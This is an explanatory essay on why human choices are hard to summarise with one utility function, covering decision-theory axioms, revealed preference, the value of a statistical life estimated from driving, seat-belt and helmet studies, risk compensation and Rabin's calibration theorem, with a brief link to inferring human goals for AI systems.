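# Why human behaviour is hard to describe with a single goal

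## What it means to assign a goal to a person

Economists, philosophers and computer scientists often explain what a person does by assigning the person a goal. In decision theory, the study of how choices relate to beliefs and desires, a goal is a utility function. This is a rule that gives higher numbers to outcomes the person prefers. The explanation works if the person chooses what scores best under the rule. It is complete if a single goal, meaning one fixed utility function, accounts for every choice the person makes.

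Two ordinary cases show why it is hard to assign a single goal to a person. A driver crosses town to save a few dollars on a purchase. He knows the trip carries a tiny risk of a fatal crash, yet if asked, he would say that no sum of money is worth dying for. It is unclear whether his words and actions fit a single ranking of outcomes. In the second case, a woman leaves her hometown for a city where she knows nobody because she wants to become a different person, with other tastes and ambitions. If she succeeds, she will rank outcomes differently than she did when she chose to move, and it is unclear which ranking should count as hers. Both cases raise the question of whether one utility function can describe a person, and how anyone could find out.

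### Preferences and the numbers that stand for them

A utility function is based on preferences, which compare options. A person weakly prefers A to B if she finds A at least as good as B, and her preference ordering is the ranking these comparisons produce. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives two basic conditions on this ordering. Completeness requires that, for any two options, she weakly prefers at least one to the other. If she weakly prefers each to the other, she is indifferent between them. Transitivity requires that if she weakly prefers A to B and B to C, she also weakly prefers A to C. For a finite set of options, both conditions hold exactly when there is an ordinal utility function u, which assigns each option a number so that u(A) ≥ u(B) if and only if she weakly prefers A to B.

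To say that a person has the goal of maximising utility is only to say that they never choose an option when one they rank higher is available. They need not want utility or feel it. The textbook chapter *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* illustrates such a ranking with a sheet of lined paper on which Jill writes the options, with better ones on higher lines and ties on the same line. Completeness means that every option has a place on the sheet, and transitivity means that no option needs two places. Any numbers that increase up the page can then serve as utilities.

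An ordinal scale doesn't help with the driver, because his trip is a gamble. Suppose one even-odds gamble has prizes with utilities 2 and 4, and another has prizes with utilities 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first gamble looks better. If the 5 is relabelled as 10, the four prizes stay in the same order, but the averages become 3 and 5, and the second gamble looks better. In 1926 Frank Ramsey proposed using a person's attitude to gambles to fix the distances between outcomes, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed the idea in 1944. Suppose someone prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam gets a utility of 0 and Cardiff gets 1, Bangkok must get 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 0.75. That figure is the lottery's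 expected utility, which is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved which people can be described in this way. Their theorem adds two conditions, continuity and independence, to completeness and transitivity. Continuity requires that if B lies between A and C in the ranking, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B. Independence requires that if B is at least as good as A, then a lottery that gives B with probability p and C otherwise is at least as good as one that gives A with probability p and C otherwise, for any C. A person's preferences over lotteries meet all four conditions if and only if there is a utility function under which she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. This function is unique except for its zero point and unit, which can be chosen freely, as with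 Fahrenheit and Celsius.

Anyone whose preferences meet these four conditions can be represented as maximising the expected value of some number attached to outcomes. The theorem does not show whether any actual person meets them, and the example of the driver already puts one in doubt. Many people say they would not accept any chance of losing their life in return for $10, which would violate continuity. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the same people would presumably cross a street, where a car might hit them, to pick up a $10 bill they had dropped. They may accept continuity in practice, or they may never have thought of the crossing as a gamble, and we can't tell which by watching them cross.

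Economists who apply the theory to real people need further assumptions. In *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, the philosopher Daniel Hausman (2023) counts five behind even the ordinal version: completeness, transitivity, independence from context, stability over the period under study, and a link that makes preferences determine choices. He grants that all five have counterexamples but defends them as idealisations that are reasonable enough for someone picking a car from a short list. They fit the mover much less well, because her plan is meant to change her preferences.

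### Reading a ranking off choices

Nobody can see a person's preference ordering, so economists usually infer it from what the person chooses, not from what they say. They call a preference inferred this way a revealed preference. Paul Samuelson began this line of work in 1938, hoping to free consumer theory from talk of inner states.

An example adapted from the book *Money-Pump Arguments* shows how a goal can be inferred from a person's choices, and how the inference can fail. In 1955, a dean offers candidates two of three contracts at a time. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000, B an associate professorship at $5,500, and C an assistant professorship at $6,000. One candidate chooses A over B, B over C, and A over C. Her choices rank the contracts A, B, C, and the utilities 3, 2 and 1 rationalise them, meaning that she always chose the option with the higher utility. Another candidate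 also chooses A over B and B over C, because each time the grander title costs him only $500. But he chooses C over A, because $1,000 is too much to pay for a title. No utilities can rationalise his choices, since they would have to satisfy u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A), which is impossible. Offering him all three contracts at once does not help, because whichever one he picks, there is another that he chooses over it when offered just those two.

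The general test is the weak axiom of revealed preference, which requires that someone who picks x when y is available never picks y without also picking x when both are available. If a person's choices pass this test for every set of options, they define a complete and transitive ranking, and the person always chooses the highest-ranked options available.

The second candidate's preferences may be a mistake because they can lose him money. In the story, the dean charges him $20 for each swap, from A to C, from C to B and from B back to A, which leaves him with his original contract and $60 poorer. A candidate who foresaw the whole sequence would stop partway, though other versions of the trap work even on people with foresight. This argument concerns how people ought to choose. The evidence that they actually choose in cycles is weaker than its reputation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia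 of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, researchers long treated violations of transitivity as commonplace, but later reassessments found that the experiments often mix choices made at different times. A person who takes A over B in spring and B over A in autumn may have changed her mind without ever holding cyclic preferences. Similarly, the mover's old and new rankings can each be consistent, and the axioms allow her to change from one to the other.

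Choice data also make the theory look better supported than it is. A person who must take one of two options will take one even if she has no idea how to compare them, so her choices will appear to satisfy completeness. An analyst can also remove any cycle by counting "C when the alternative is A" and "C when the alternative is B" as different options. Taken far enough, this relabelling allows a utility function to fit any behaviour.

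### Wants, beliefs and procedure

At the end of *Romeo and Juliet*, Romeo finds Juliet apparently dead and takes poison. She is alive, so his options include eloping with her. If his choice defined his preferences, it would follow that he preferred dying to eloping. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* uses this case to argue against the idea that choice defines preference. The objection seems decisive, because we can't infer what Romeo wanted from what he did without knowing what he believed.

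A person's choice depends on what they want, what they believe, and how they decide. They may decide by planning carefully, following a habit, or giving in to the nearest temptation. An observer who assigns the person a goal must therefore also make assumptions about their beliefs and how they decide.

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built this division into a statistical model. The model takes the path of a simulated walker through a small grid of streets with places to eat, and infers which combinations of utilities, beliefs and decision procedure would make that path likely. Some of the walkers discount hyperbolically, so a reward d steps away counts for only 1/(1 + d) of its full value. For example, a vegetarian café five steps away might be worth 10, and a donut store three steps along the same route worth 6. At the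 start the café counts for 10/6, or about 1.7, and the donuts for 6/4, or 1.5, so the walker sets out for the café. At the door of the store the donuts count for 6 and the café, now two steps away, for about 3.3. A walker who did not foresee this change goes into the store, while one who did takes a longer route that avoids it.

An observer who has seen only the walker's longer route to the café could assign her different goals, or none in particular, depending on what the observer assumes about her beliefs, how she chooses her steps, and what she could want. If she knows the streets and plans around her own temptations, she wants the café. If she doesn't know that a noodle shop in the area has closed, she may have wanted noodles and settled for the café. If she picks her steps largely at random, the route is hardly evidence of any want. And if a walk can be worth something in itself, perhaps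 she likes long walks and the food is incidental.

Counting choices does not solve the problem. Evans and colleagues gave their model, which allows for temptation, three episodes in which a walker ate at the donut chain twice and at the café once. It put the probability that the walker preferred the café at 0.59, while a model that did not allow for temptation inferred a preference for donuts. That probability is not much better than even, and it rises if the analyst starts out more doubtful that the walker acts at random. The researchers also showed 120 people episodes in which the walker seemed to favour the café, then asked them to rate explanations of later paths similar to those given to the model. They rated explanations involving temptation highest. This suggests that people find such explanations natural, but it cannot show that the explanations are correct, because there was no real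 walker whose wants could be checked.

In 1954 Leonard Savage proved that if a person's preferences among acts satisfy his axioms, they determine both a probability function for her beliefs and a utility function for her wants. This does not show that an observer can work out her goal from her behaviour alone. The theorem requires her preferences over every possible pairing of outcomes with states of the world, including "acts" nobody could perform, such as one that brings a miserable wet stroll whether or not it rains. The observer must also assume that she chooses what she prefers in order to infer her preferences from her behaviour, and that assumption is in dispute for a walker who gives in at the door of the donut store.

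### No goal, several goals, or a goal out of sight

When a single goal doesn't fit a person's behaviour, people draw three different conclusions and often fail to distinguish between them. For example, a woman might smoke every day, wish to quit, and regret each cigarette.

One possible conclusion is that the smoker has no goal about smoking. On this view, she smokes when she sees cigarettes and condemns smoking when someone asks, but has no underlying ranking of the outcomes. Choices that cycle or reverse within a short period would support this view, provided no sensible redescription of the options makes them consistent.

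Saying that she has several goals, or goals that change, is a different claim. She might rank health above smoking before breakfast and smoking above health after dinner, with each ranking orderly while it lasts. Her choices should then be consistent within each period but change from one to the other.

Or she may have one goal that we cannot tell from her behaviour. She may want to quit and keep failing, or she may be content to smoke and say otherwise. Only one of these is true, but her daily cigarette is consistent with both. This is a problem of identification, which concerns whether even unlimited data could single out one explanation. Watching her for another ten years might not help, and there is a proof that, in general, behaviour alone is not enough to distinguish a goal from a faulty way of pursuing it.

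Whether a person has a hidden goal or no goal at all matters for policy. Many behavioural economists treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to recover the underlying preferences, so that policy can serve those instead. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* criticises this approach as psychologically and philosophically problematic. If the smoker has no stable underlying preferences, the economists will still produce an answer, but it will come from their assumptions about what counts as a mistake.

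Agent foundations is the mathematical study of what it means for a person or a machine to have goals and act on them. The field takes up the question because of one proposal for controlling AI systems, which Paul Christiano describes in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*: observe what a user says and does, infer the user's preferences, and then try to improve the world according to those preferences. Christiano's "easy" version of the problem grants the system unlimited computing power and unlimited data about human behaviour, so the only difficulty left is working out the preferences from the data. Besides data, the inference needs a model of how people act on their goals. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) note that decades of cognitive science and behavioural economics have not produced an accurate one.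 They ask how accurate the model has to be, because if small errors in it could ruin the inferred goal, the whole approach would look doomed.

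## What driving reveals about the value people place on their lives

A driver may cross town to save a few dollars and still say that no sum of money is worth dying for. If he means that staying alive comes before everything else, and he knows that driving can kill, his trip is inconsistent with what he says. Someone with that goal would always take the option with the lowest chance of death, and would consider money only when choosing between equally safe options. Since sitting at home is safer than driving, he would stay there however much he could save by going.

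A man who says no amount of money is worth his life, yet drives somewhere to save $5, may still have a single goal. Suppose he values survival very highly but not infinitely. Each extra dollar is worth 1 point of utility to him while he is alive and nothing once he is dead, and being alive is worth 10 million points more than being dead. If a trip saves $5 and carries a 1 in 5 million chance of death, he gains 5 points and loses an expected 10 million ÷ 5 million = 2 points, so he goes. If someone offers him any sum he likes in return for certain death, he loses 10 million points and gains nothing by accepting, so he refuses. The same utility function explains both choices. His claim is true of certain death, and it is wrong only if he means it to cover small risks as well.

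### A price on risk

Economists summarise this trade-off in a figure that they call the value of a statistical life. It is the rate at which a person trades money for small changes in the risk of death, expressed per death avoided. The figure follows from expected utility with two outcomes, alive and dead. Let a(w) be the utility of being alive with wealth w, let d be the utility of being dead, and let p be the chance of dying. The person's expected utility is

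(1 − p) × a(w) + p × d

If the chance of dying rises by a small amount Δp, the person loses [a(w) − d] × Δp. If wealth rises by a small amount Δw, the person gains about (1 − p) × a′(w) × Δw, where a′(w) is the utility of one more dollar. The person breaks even when the gain equals the loss. In everyday life p is tiny, so 1 − p is practically 1, and the break-even rate is

Δw / Δp = [a(w) − d] / a′(w)

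This ratio is the value of a statistical life. It measures how much better being alive is than being dead, in units of the value of one more dollar. For the driver above, it is 10 million ÷ 1, or $10 million.

The value of a statistical life is based on what people would pay to avoid small risks of death. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to eliminate a 1 in 100,000 risk of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. None of them has said how much money they would accept in exchange for certain death, and the $10 million figure can't be scaled to large risks. Someone paid enough to accept a large risk would be much richer, so an extra dollar would matter less to him. The price per unit of risk therefore rises as the risk grows, and there may be no amount that would compensate someone for certain death.

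NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026), a bulletin from the US road-safety agency, estimates that 36,640 people died in American traffic crashes in 2025, or 1.10 for every 100 million miles that vehicles travelled. A 20-mile trip therefore carries a risk of death of about 1 in 4.5 million (20 × 1.10 ÷ 100,000,000). For analysts who weigh the costs and benefits of safety rules, the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives a value of $14.2 million per statistical life in 2025. Multiplying the risk by this value prices the risk of the trip at about $3.12. By that standard, driving 20 miles to save money is worthwhile only if the saving, after fuel and time, is more than about $3.12.

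The $3.12 includes the risk to other people as well as to the driver, because the death rate counts everyone killed on the road, including passengers and pedestrians. The average driver's own chance of dying on the trip is therefore lower than 1 in 4.5 million. The death rate also varies by state. At Massachusetts's rate of 0.57 deaths per 100 million miles, the risk on the same trip is valued at $1.62, and at New Mexico's rate of 1.59 it is valued at $4.52.

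The $14.2 million figure also does not measure how much this driver values his life, and his own choices can only set limits on that value. If he knowingly takes a 0.00000022 risk of death for a net gain of $5, he values a statistical life at no more than 5 ÷ 0.00000022, or about $22.7 million. If he goes for a net gain of $1, the limit drops to about $4.5 million. A trip he turns down would set a lower limit. One driver's errands are unlikely to give a precise figure, and he may not show the same attitude to risk when he insures his car. Economists have looked instead for cases in which many people face a similar trade-off between safety and something else.

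### Speed limits and seat belts

In 1987 the US government let states raise the speed limit on rural interstate highways from 55 to 65 mph, but not on urban ones. In *Using mandated speed limits to measure the value of a statistical life* (2004), Ashenfelter and Greenstone treated a state's decision to raise the limit as accepting more deaths in exchange for shorter travel times. Cars were becoming safer in those years, which would hide some of the increase in deaths. The two economists therefore compared the roads where the limit rose with similar roads where it stayed the same, according to The Daily Princetonian's *Professors calculate monetary statistical value of human life* (2002).

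The study found that drivers sped up by only about 2.5 mph, or 4%, while the fatality rate rose by roughly 35%. Drivers saved about 125,000 hours for each life lost. At the average hourly wage of a little over $12, that time was worth $1.54 million in 1997 dollars, or about $3.1 million in 2025 dollars.

Ashenfelter and Greenstone treat the $1.54 million as an upper bound on the value that states which raised their speed limits placed on a statistical life. These states accepted one more death for every $1.54 million worth of time saved. If they had valued a life more highly, they would have kept the old limit. The estimate's sampling error is about a third of its size. The economists also tried to estimate the value itself from which states adopted the new limit, but the results were too imprecise to be of much use.

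Even so, the bound is less than a quarter of the Department of Transportation's figure. One reason for caution is that states made this choice rather than drivers. A legislature answers to hauliers, commuters and people who never use the road, and the people who saved time were not necessarily the people who died. A driver who disliked the new limit could keep to 55, but he could not slow down the cars around him.

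The bound also assumes that the states correctly predicted the effects of the higher limit. Suppose legislators were right about the time savings but expected deaths to rise by 10% instead of 35%. They would have expected to save 3.5 times as many hours per death as they actually did, worth about $5.4 million in 1997 dollars. They could then have valued a statistical life at $5 million and still voted for the higher limit. In a companion article, *Estimating the Value of a Statistical Life*, Ashenfelter and Greenstone drew attention to omitted variables and publication bias in work of this kind, and suspected that the same problems affect estimates of what people will pay for safety in other settings.

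The person who chooses whether to wear a seat belt also bears most of the risk. Fastening it takes a moment and causes some discomfort, but it lowers the chance of death. *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research* (Maheshri and Winston, 2026) cites crash tests in which belts cut the risk of a fatal accident by 45%. On the 20-mile trip, that would lower the risk by about 1 in 10 million. For someone who values a statistical life at $5 million, the belt is worth about 50 cents a trip. If he leaves it off, either he would pay more than 50 cents to avoid the nuisance or he doesn't believe the belt helps him that much.

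*Automobile Seatbelt Usage and the Value of Statistical Life* (Viscusi and Hakes, 2007) compared what people said about risk with whether they wore seatbelts. Belt use implied values of a statistical life from $1.9 million to $8.4 million, which were not statistically different from the values respondents stated in the survey. People who stated higher values were also more likely to wear a belt. This is fairly good evidence that people put a price on risk, because it would be odd for their words and actions to agree if they had no such trade-off in mind. But the range is wide, so finding no statistical difference between the stated and implied values is not a very demanding test of whether they agree.

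The seat-belt data also allow another explanation. *The Rationality of Automobile Seatbelt Usage* (Hakes and Viscusi, 2004), an earlier version of the work, used answers from 465 adults. Non-smokers were more likely to wear belts, and so were people whose beliefs about risk responded strongly to the actual risks. Smokers may care less about living longer, or they may care as much as anyone but think that accidents and lung cancer mostly happen to other people.

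### When a mistaken belief looks like a low value on life

A driver weighs a trip by multiplying the value he places on a statistical life by the risk he thinks he is running. His choices are difficult to interpret because they reveal only this product, which can be the same for different combinations of value and perceived risk.

Suppose a driver values a statistical life at $10 million but thinks the roads are ten times safer than they are. He treats a 20-mile trip as if its risk cost him 22 cents. An economist who assumes he knows the true risk of death, 0.00000022, divides 22 cents by it and concludes that he values a statistical life at $1 million. A second driver who knows the true risk and does value a statistical life at $1 million would accept and refuse the same trips. As long as the first driver is wrong by the same factor everywhere, observing more trips will not distinguish them.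 But they have different goals, and only the first would drive less if someone told him the true risk. A machine inferring goals from unbelted driving would face the same ambiguity.

The value an economist infers from driving equals the value drivers actually place on their lives, multiplied by the risk they believe they face and divided by the actual risk. The inferred value is therefore too low when drivers underestimate the danger and too high when they exaggerate it.

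One way to solve this problem is to ask people what they believe. Killeen (2025), in *A New Experimental Method for Estimating Demand for Non-market Goods*, did this with passengers at motorcycle taxi stands in Nairobi, where only about 3% of passengers wore helmets. Surveyors asked passengers how likely they were to die in a motorcycle accident during a helmet's five-year life, and how well a helmet would protect them. About a third of the passengers, chosen at random, heard about a study in which helmets cut deaths by 42%. Others heard about a study from Thailand that put the figure at about 70%, and the rest heard about neither study.

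Each passenger then named the smallest cash payment he would prefer to a free helmet. The surveyor revealed a random amount between 5 and 600 Kenyan shillings. If this amount was at least as much as the passenger had named, he got it in cash, and otherwise he got the helmet. The sum he named determined whether he got cash but not how much, so he had no reason to misstate his valuation. Because the helmet was a gift, passengers could also state a high valuation without having cash on hand.

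Passengers who heard neither study overestimated helmets, thinking on average that one would prevent 79% of deaths. Hearing the 42% study lowered this average to 65%. Given what passengers believed about accidents, this meant that the average chance they assigned to a helmet saving their life fell from 2.22% to 1.41%, a drop of 0.81 percentage points. The study also lowered the amount they would give up for a helmet by about $3, in dollars adjusted for Kenyan prices. Dividing $3 by 0.0081 gives a value of a statistical life of roughly $370. Killeen's preferred calculation, which also uses differences in how dangerous passengers thought motorcycles were, gives $224, or about 5% of annual income, with a 95% range of $34 to $429.

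It matters that Killeen worked from the change in demand rather than the total price people put on a helmet, because passengers also wanted helmets to prevent injuries, which bring hospital bills and lost wages. New information about deaths should not change the value of these other benefits, so the change in demand isolates what passengers would pay for survival.

The result would have been very different if Killeen had assumed that passengers knew the risks. The median measured chance of a fatal accident over five years was about 1 in 4,000, although official counts may miss some deaths. The median passenger believed it was 1 in 1,000, and the average belief, pulled up by some very high answers, was 3.4%. These beliefs were almost unrelated to how much people rode. Passengers who knew an accident victim thought motorcycles were more dangerous, and passengers surveyed on a rainy day estimated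 the five-year risk to be about twice as high.

Killeen divided each passenger's valuation of a helmet by the measured reduction in risk, as some earlier researchers had done, and got an average value of a statistical life above $380,000. This is higher than $224 partly because the cruder method attributes the helmet's whole worth to survival. But other calculations from measured risk, which did allow for the helmet's other benefits, gave values from below zero to more than $15,000 for the same passengers and helmets, depending on the statistical controls.

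There are reasons to be cautious about the $224 estimate. The method requires that errors in the beliefs people report are unrelated to which study they heard. A passenger who repeated a lower figure out of politeness, without believing it, would violate this requirement. Killeen's best reply is that passengers who heard the 42% study also gave up helmets more readily, which politeness would hardly explain, and that leaving out any one group did not change the estimate much. However, when he left out the passengers who had heard neither study, the estimate rose to $395, with a range from below zero to $1,038. His model also assumes that passengers maximise expected utility. The experiment can measure the price people put on risk if they have one, but it did not test whether they do.

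People in Nairobi may value being alive as much as richer people do, even though their value of a statistical life is only $224. That value is the utility of staying alive rather than dying, divided by the utility of one more dollar. A poor person gets more utility from a dollar because it buys things he badly needs. Killeen compares his figure with one of $700,000 that other economists obtained from wealthy international travellers in Sierra Leone. The travellers earned about $75,000 a year, roughly 16 times the $4,750 earned by the median passenger in Nairobi. Suppose both groups get the same utility from being alive, and the utility of one more dollar is inversely proportional to income raised to the power 2.9. A dollar then gives the travellers about 3,000 times less utility, which is enough to explain the whole gap. A power of about 3 is in line with estimates from other kinds of choices.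 The same utility function could therefore produce both figures, though the comparison shows only that this is possible. Belief in an afterlife would also lower the figure, since it makes death less bad relative to life.

### Other goals behind the same driving

These studies all assume that people put a price on risk. In the early 1980s the psychologist Gerald Wilde proposed instead that drivers aim for a target level of risk. He argued that they speed up or pay less attention when the road feels safer than that level, and take more care when it feels more dangerous. The economist Sam Peltzman had already argued in 1975 that American drivers responded to compulsory safety devices by driving more dangerously, and that this cancelled out most or all of the benefit.

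If Wilde is right, better brakes and belts save nobody in the long run, because drivers offset the extra safety by taking more risks. But a driver who puts a price on risk will also offset some of the extra safety. Suppose a mile at speed s has a time cost of h/s, where h is the value of an hour, and a risk cost of k × s³. The driver minimizes the sum of the two by choosing a speed equal to the fourth root of h/3k. Say this is 60 mph. He then gets a seat belt that cuts his risk at every speed by 45%, so k falls to 55% of its original value.

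| What the driver does | New speed | Change in risk per mile |
|---|---|---|
| Drives as before, out of habit | 60 mph | down 45% |
| Weighs a price on risk against time | about 70 mph | down 14% |
| Restores his target level of risk | about 73 mph | none |

The cube is only an assumption, and real drivers also respond in ways other than changing speed. Still, faster driving in safer cars is weak evidence for a target, because both theories predict it and their predictions in this example differ by 3 mph.

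The better test is whether the risk goes back to its old level, but that is hard to observe. A driver's chance of dying is his chance of crashing multiplied by his chance of dying if he crashes. If belts cut the chance of dying in a crash by 45%, belted drivers would have to crash about 82% more often to cancel the benefit. Maheshri and Winston point out that most research relies on police reports, which cover only people who have crashed and so can't show how belts affect the chance of a crash. Comparing belted drivers with unbelted ones doesn't solve this either, because cautious people are more likely to wear belts. Maheshri and Winston argue that the problem remains whether drivers are perfectly rational or prone to bias, since both kinds adjust to how safe they feel.

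Evidence from whole populations avoids some of these difficulties, and it counts against full compensation, in which drivers take enough extra risk to cancel the benefit of a safety measure. Compulsory seat belt laws in the US reduced road deaths. Belt use had no significant effect on deaths among people outside the vehicles, who should have suffered most if belted drivers had become reckless. Maheshri and Winston report that the American road death rate fell by an average of 3% a year from 1920 to 2010, which would leave it at about 6% of its 1920 level. Partial compensation is much more plausible. In earlier work with a colleague, Maheshri and Winston found that riskier driving appeared to offset the benefits of early airbags and antilock brakes.

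A defender of Wilde can reply that the target concerns deaths per person or per hour, not per mile, or that it has fallen as people have grown richer. But a target that can move will fit any record. By NHTSA's count, deaths per 100 million miles rose from 1.11 in 2019 to 1.38 in 2021, then fell to 1.10 in 2025. Saying that drivers wanted more danger for a while and then wanted less adds nothing to these figures unless we can find out what the target is before looking at the deaths.

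People may also care how they die. After hijackers crashed four airliners on 11 September 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argued that they were avoiding a "dread risk", an unlikely event that kills many people at once, and so exposed themselves to a greater risk on the road. He first estimated that this led to about 350 additional road deaths in the last three months of 2001, and later estimated about 1,500 over the twelve months after the attacks.

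Researchers dispute how many more people died on US roads after the September 11 attacks because travellers drove instead of flying. Any estimate depends on how many people would have died on the roads without the attacks, which nobody can observe, and on whether the additional deaths were of people who had given up flying. Some economists put the toll as high as 2,300. Other researchers found that the rise was concentrated in the Northeast, near the attacks in New York, and blamed stress and impaired driving there more than a switch from planes to cars. If they are right, most of those deaths are not evidence of how people choose between ways of travelling.

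The people who did switch to driving could still have had a single goal, because a utility function can rank death in a hijacking as worse than death in a car crash. At the 2025 death rate, driving 600 miles carries a risk of death of about 1 in 150,000. Suppose the true risk of flying the same distance is 1 in 10 million. A traveller who knows both risks and chooses the car for safety alone must consider death on the plane about 66 times as bad as death on the road. That seems extreme, though perhaps not for someone who imagines the last minutes of a hijacked flight. He would make the same choice if he thought both deaths equally bad but believed that one plane in 150,000 would now be hijacked or crash. Or he might mainly have wanted to avoid the new queues at airport security. Passenger numbers and road deaths aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations. Someone would have had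 to ask travellers in the autumn of 2001 how likely they thought another hijacking was, and then see whether they went back to flying when they learned the odds.

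## Whether one attitude to risk fits all of a person's choices

Inferring a person's goal from their driving requires guessing how dangerous they think a trip is. A bet on a coin toss avoids this problem, because everyone knows the odds and only money is at stake. Bets therefore give a cleaner test of whether one utility function can cover all of a person's choices about risk.

In expected utility theory, people are cautious about money because an extra dollar matters less to a rich person than to a poor one. The curve that gives the utility of each level of wealth therefore flattens as wealth rises, a shape economists call concave. Suppose a man has $40,000 and his utility is the square root of his wealth, so his current utility is 200. Someone offers him an even chance of losing $30,000 or gaining $33,000. He would end up with either $10,000, for a utility of 100, or $73,000, for a utility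 of about 270. The average is about 185, which is less than 200, so he refuses, even though the bet would make him money on average.

If we divide both sums by 300, he stands to lose $100 or gain $110. The two utilities are about 199.75 and 200.27, and their average is slightly above 200, so he accepts. His curve is almost straight over a range of $210, so he cares about little except the average gain. Many real people would refuse both bets. We could make the man refuse the small one by bending his curve more sharply, but the same curve would then have to describe his choices when the stakes are large.

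### From a $100 bet to a $1,000 bet

Rabin (2000), in *Diminishing Marginal Utility of Wealth Cannot Explain Risk Aversion*, showed how quickly the utility of extra wealth would have to fall to explain why people refuse small bets. He considered someone who, at every level of wealth, refuses a 50-50 bet to lose $100 or gain $110. If she maximises the expected utility of her wealth, she must also refuse a 50-50 bet to lose $1,000 or gain any sum, however large.

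Let U(W) be her utility at wealth W. Because she refuses the small bet,

U(W + 110) − U(W) ≤ U(W) − U(W − 100)

The 110 dollars she could gain are worth no more to her than the 100 dollars she could lose, so the average dollar gained is worth at most 100/110, or 10/11, as much as the average dollar lost. Her curve flattens as she gets richer, so the last dollar gained is worth no more than the average dollar gained, and the last dollar lost is worth at least as much as the average dollar lost. A dollar at wealth W + 110 is therefore worth at most 10/11 as much as a dollar at W − 100.

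These two points are $210 apart. Since she refuses the bet at every level of wealth, the value of a dollar must fall by at least another eleventh with each further $210. After $2,100, a dollar is worth at most (10/11)¹⁰, or 39%, of its original value, and after $21,000 it is worth less than 1/13,000 of it. People who get a $21,000 raise still value money far more than that.

A $210 step is too large to prove the claim about the $1,000 bet, but the same reasoning with smaller steps proves it. Let r be the utility she loses when her wealth falls from W to W − 100.

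Take the gains first. The first $110 is worth at most r. At W + 110 she refuses the bet again, so the next $110 is worth no more than the $100 just below it. That $100 is the flatter part of the first $110, so it accounts for at most 10/11 of its worth. Each further $110 is therefore worth at most 10/11 as much as the one before, and however much she wins, the total cannot exceed

r × (1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + …) = 11r

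For the losses, divide the $1,000 into five blocks of $200. The first block costs her at least 2r, because the second $100 hurts at least as much as the first. At W − 200 she refuses the bet again, so losing another $100 costs at least as much as the $110 just above. That $110 is the steeper part of a $200 block, so it accounts for at least 110/200 of the block's worth. The $100 after that costs at least as much again. Each block therefore costs at least 2 × 110/200 = 1.1 times as much as the one before, and losing $1,000 costs at least

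2r × (1 + 1.1 + 1.1² + 1.1³ + 1.1⁴) ≈ 12.2r

No prize is worth more than 11r, so she refuses. Rabin proved the general theorem in a companion paper, *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory*, assuming only that utility rises with wealth along a concave curve.

Rabin's argument doesn't need the assumption that she refuses the bet at every level of wealth, which is easy to question because nobody has watched one person turn down the same bet both when poor and when a millionaire. If she refuses an even bet to lose $100 or gain $125 whenever she has less than $100,000, and her utility curve doesn't get steeper above that, then with $90,000 she will also refuse an even bet to lose $600 or gain $36 billion.

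Some direct evidence also supports the assumption. In 2013 James Cox and others offered 41 German students a choice between a certain sum and an even chance of getting €100 less or €110 more than that sum. The sums ranged from €3,000 to €110,000, and a majority took the certain sum each time. The researchers could afford this only because they arranged with a casino for each student to have a small chance of being paid.

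Rabin also discusses a bet that the economist Paul Samuelson offered a colleague in the 1960s, with an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $200. The colleague refused it but said he would take 100 such bets together. The package yields $5,000 on average, with a 1 in 2,300 chance of losing any money. Samuelson proved that someone who maximises expected utility and refuses the single bet over a wide enough range of wealth must refuse the package too, and he concluded that his colleague was wrong to want it. Rabin thinks the theory is at fault, because nearly everyone would want the package. He adds that people might turn down one bet a day for 100 days but accept all 100 on the same afternoon. If so, their choices depend on how many bets they consider at once, which a utility curve over wealth can't represent.

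### Wealth, or gains and losses

Rabin's own explanation is loss aversion, the tendency for a loss to affect people more than a gain of the same size. It is a form of reference dependence, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a starting point, not as final states. Suppose a dollar lost counts twice as much as a dollar gained. A 50–50 bet to lose $100 or gain $110 then scores ½ × 110 − ½ × 200 = −45, so the person refuses it. But he accepts a 50–50 bet to lose $1,000 if the prize is more than $2,000, so refusing the small bet no longer commits him to an absurd choice about the large one.

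Cox and Sadiraj (2001), in *Risk Aversion and Expected Utility Theory*, objected that Rabin had refuted only one version of expected utility theory. The theory requires a person to weight the utility of each outcome by its probability, but it leaves open what counts as an outcome. If outcomes are levels of final wealth, Rabin's argument holds. If they are amounts of income, meaning gains and losses, refusing a small bet at every level of wealth shows the shape of only a short stretch of the utility curve around zero. Cox and Sadiraj gave the example of a curve that bends between a loss of $100 and a gain of $100 and is straight on either side. Someone with this curve refuses the $100 bet however rich he is, but will risk $1,000 on a coin toss for a prize of about $1,700 or more.

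Cox and Sadiraj acknowledge that under the income version, where only gains and losses matter, a person who becomes ten times richer should not put a dollar more into shares. They find this implausible and propose a third version, in which utility depends on both initial wealth and income but doesn't simply add the two together.

In *Formalizing reference dependence and initial wealth in Rabin's calibration theorem* (2005), Wakker replied to a later version of their paper. He argued that utility of income is just another name for reference dependence, and is therefore a major departure from expected utility as economists had understood it.

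Two offers that lead to the same final wealth illustrate his point. A woman with $10,000 can keep it or take an even bet to lose $100 or gain $110. On another day she has $9,900 and can choose between a gift of $100 and an even chance of $210 or nothing. Both times the safe option leaves her with $10,000, and the risky one with $9,900 or $10,110. If she cares only about final wealth, she must choose the same way on both days. If losses count double, she refuses the first bet, as before. But the second offer contains no losses, so she prefers the gamble, which is worth $105 to her on average, to the $100 gift.

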